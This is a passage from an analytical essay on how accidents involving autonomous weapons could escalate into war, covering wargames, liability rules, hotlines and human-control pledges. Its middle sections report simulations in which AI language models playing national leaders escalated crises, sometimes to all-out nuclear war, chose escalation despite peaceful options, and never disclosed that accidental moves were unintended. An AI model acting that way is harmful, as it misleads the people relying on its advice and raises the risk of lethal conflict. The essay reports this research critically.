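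Since every attacker pleads accident, the plea doesn't help State B distinguish accidents from deliberate strikes. To be believed, State A has to do something that is easier for an honest state than a dishonest one, such as opening the drone's records to neutral engineers. Suppose State A does this after four of the six accidents but refuses after the other two, because the records would show State C how to disguise its radars. Suppose it also produces convincing fake records after one of the six deliberate strikes and refuses after the other five. If State A opens its records, the chance that the strike was deliberate is one in five, or 20 per cent. If it refuses, the chance is five in seven, or about 71 per cent.

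State A would have an innocent reason to refuse in two of those seven cases, but State B cannot tell which two. An army that keeps legitimate secrets therefore faces a higher risk of retaliation.

These numbers are invented, and a real government would have far fewer cases to learn from. It might rely on its general view of State A, which could be far too trusting or far too suspicious. It might also learn from attacks on other countries, so one state's false pleas can make another state's honest ones harder to believe.

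### How an accident could become a war

Some of the danger comes from the speed of the weapons. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, reports that Chinese scholars write of a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans of "hyperwar", meaning combat too fast for people to follow. Commanders in such a war could lose control over escalation and find it harder to end the fighting. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a similar fear of "flash wars".

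*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares the danger of escalation with flash crashes in financial markets. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour as trading programs reacted to one another. The fall ended after an exchange automatically paused trading in one futures contract for five seconds. Hostile armies have no outside body that can pause both sides' weapons. Each could program a pause into its own, but it would fear that the other side would keep firing.

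The earlier case of the patrol drone and the air-defence battery shows how fast escalation could happen. If each machine answers the other within two seconds, ten responses take at most 20 seconds. An officer alerted at the first shot may still be reading the alert when the last shot lands.

The officer then has to work out what the other side intended, and accurate records may make this harder. State A's drone recorded that a foreign radar locked on to it and that a missile followed. The battery recorded that a foreign aircraft jammed its radar, which it was instructed to treat as the start of an attack. Both records are accurate, and each seems to show that the other side started the fight. Neither government could tell that the fight was an accident without comparing records, and they would have to do so before either responded to its losses.

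Such a spiral can also begin with a deliberate attack that the other side sees as far more threatening than the commanders expected. Better software would not prevent this, because the machine did what the commanders wanted.

In the RAND wargame, the best-known test of these ideas with human players, the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Wong and colleagues concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate, and that crewed weapons may deter better than uncrewed ones.

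RAND calls the study exploratory, and its summary of the findings does not give the number of players. A wargame can show that an escalating spiral is possible under its rules, but not how likely one is. RAND also reports no comparison game without autonomous weapons, so it is hard to know how much the weapons added to a crisis that might have escalated anyway.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London studied accidents more directly, using AI models instead of people. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Once a model had reached nuclear threats, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing each of its moves with a more violent one. Only that model was told that the change was an accident.

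Accidents changed 46 moves, in 18 of the 21 games. The prompts invited the models to consider telling their opponents, but no model said outright that a move was unintended. The opponents treated the accidents as deliberate aggression or as signs of an unreliable character. Twice, an accident turned a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out nuclear war.

The result fits the belief-revision example, in which a victim is suspicious of real accidents, but Payne's design partly explains it. The game reminded each model when its opponent had gone far beyond its announced intentions, so an accident could look like a broken promise. Since no model ever claimed that an action was accidental, we can't tell from the games whether an opponent would have believed the claim. Developers have since released newer models, and how a language model plays a leader is weak evidence of what a human leader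 would do.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which all five AI models tested showed some escalation, even when peaceful options were available. This finding matters mainly for governments that use such models for advice. A leader who relied on one after a stray strike might be told that the strike was deliberate.

### Whether losing a machine calms a crisis

Uncrewed weapons could also make some crises less dangerous. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had entered its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

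In *Wargame of Drones*, the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested whether the presence of a crew affects how people respond when an aircraft is shot down. He randomly assigned 28 Americans with military experience to seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to advise a commander after an invented country, Katunia, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a drone, and the other three learned that it had a crew of four, all of whom had died.

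All three teams with crewed aircraft proposed a military strike, and none of the four drone teams did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference and three of the seven teams had been inclined to strike, the chance that exactly those three would get the crewed aircraft is one in 35. A colonel on one of the crewed-aircraft teams said that "the gloves are off", while members of the drone teams joked about sending Katunia a bill.

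Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American officers using a similar scenario. They chose from five responses, from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived. This makes the small number of games less worrying.

But the study concerns a state that lost an unarmed drone, and State B lost a busload of people. Lin-Greenberg's results suggest that states respond strongly when their citizens are killed, so they offer State A little reassurance. They also suggest that State C can shoot down State A's drones with less risk of reprisal. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players may be more willing to attack drones for this reason. All the participants in the main games were American, they faced no live opponent, and elected leaders might weigh public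 opinion differently.

Greater use may offset this restraint. MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* quotes Lin-Greenberg as saying that states are more willing to use drones in disputes because they are cheaper and carry no crew. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, by Walsh and Marcus Schulzke, reports survey experiments on Americans that found important but nuanced effects on support for military action. If drones tripled the number of confrontations and halved the chance that each led to fighting, the number that led to fighting would rise by half. Neither set of experiments measures both the frequency of confrontations and the chance that each leads to fighting, so the overall result is unknown.

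### Whether agreed rules would calm the victim

Deeks, who compared the standards of care for accidents at sea, claims that if states roughly agree in advance on who is legally responsible when an autonomous system wrongly uses force, victims may react more predictably and accidents will be less likely to grow into wars. If State A's drones wrongly used force against State B, State B would know to expect an honest State A to contact it at once, switch off and retest the drones, and show that it had taken reasonable care. If State A did none of this, State B would have reason to doubt its account.

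The claim is plausible, because a victim with a recognised remedy has an alternative to force, but nobody has tested it. Researchers could do so by repeating Lin-Greenberg's games with a strike that kills civilians and telling half the teams that the attacker is bound by an agreed rule on accidents.

The content of the rule probably matters as much as the agreement. Under the standard of reasonable care that Deeks expects governments to accept, State B still has to judge how State A tested and configured its system, and the evidence for this is in the same files that would show whether the attack was deliberate. If State A had to pay for every wrong attack, regardless of care or intent, State B could claim compensation without settling whether the attack was deliberate. Deliberate strikes would also become more expensive, since State A could no longer avoid paying by claiming they were accidents.

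Compensation alone is not enough, because the attacked state also wants to know whether more attacks are coming, and a rich state might treat the payments as a running cost. A liability rule would need to treat repeated "accidents" as evidence of intent, or at least require the responsible state to suspend use of the weapon after the first.

### Hotlines and human involvement

A warning or explanation has to arrive before the victim responds. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House called these "SI incidents", after "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese statement kept the usual term. The governments also created a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which was due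 to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. The Chinese statement was one page with few details, so it is unclear whether the AI channel is meant for a stray weapon, a company's agent that breaks into a foreign network, or both. If it covers only civilian AI, a naval officer whose drone has just sunk a Chinese vessel would need the military line.

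A communication channel works only if states use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary, according to the Pentagon. India took two days to explain the missile it had accidentally fired into Pakistan in 2022, although the two countries' armies had a hotline.

Even if the attacking state calls promptly to say a strike was an accident, the other state has little reason to believe it once states know the accident excuse works. A communication channel would help more if the governments had agreed beforehand what the caller must provide, such as the weapon's position, its operating mode and a promise to ground the rest of the fleet. It would still be too slow to stop an exchange that lasts 20 seconds, but it might stop the governments from ordering a second one.

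Keeping people involved in decisions addresses the problem earlier. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has explained how this would work in practice, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

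If a person had to approve each attack, a government could no longer say that nobody had chosen the target, and investigators would have someone to question. Approval would also slow any exchange of fire. But if the rule required only that a person be involved, it could be met by a commander who approves a mission with hundreds of drones, or by an operator who spends 20 seconds on each target. Neither would make it much harder for a government to call an attack an accident. Armies will also want to keep automatic defences against missiles that arrive too fast for a person to judge.

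Rules for encounters between machines could help where people are too slow to react. In the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for their warships, including a ban on simulated attacks on each other's ships. CNAS has suggested a similar agreement for autonomous systems. State A might, for example, tell its neighbours that its patrol drones respond to a radar lock by jamming and never by firing first, and a neighbour could then stop its battery from treating jamming as an attack. Both states would reveal something an enemy could exploit, so states are more likely to agree on a few simple rules, such as minimum distances, than to publish their weapons' instructions.
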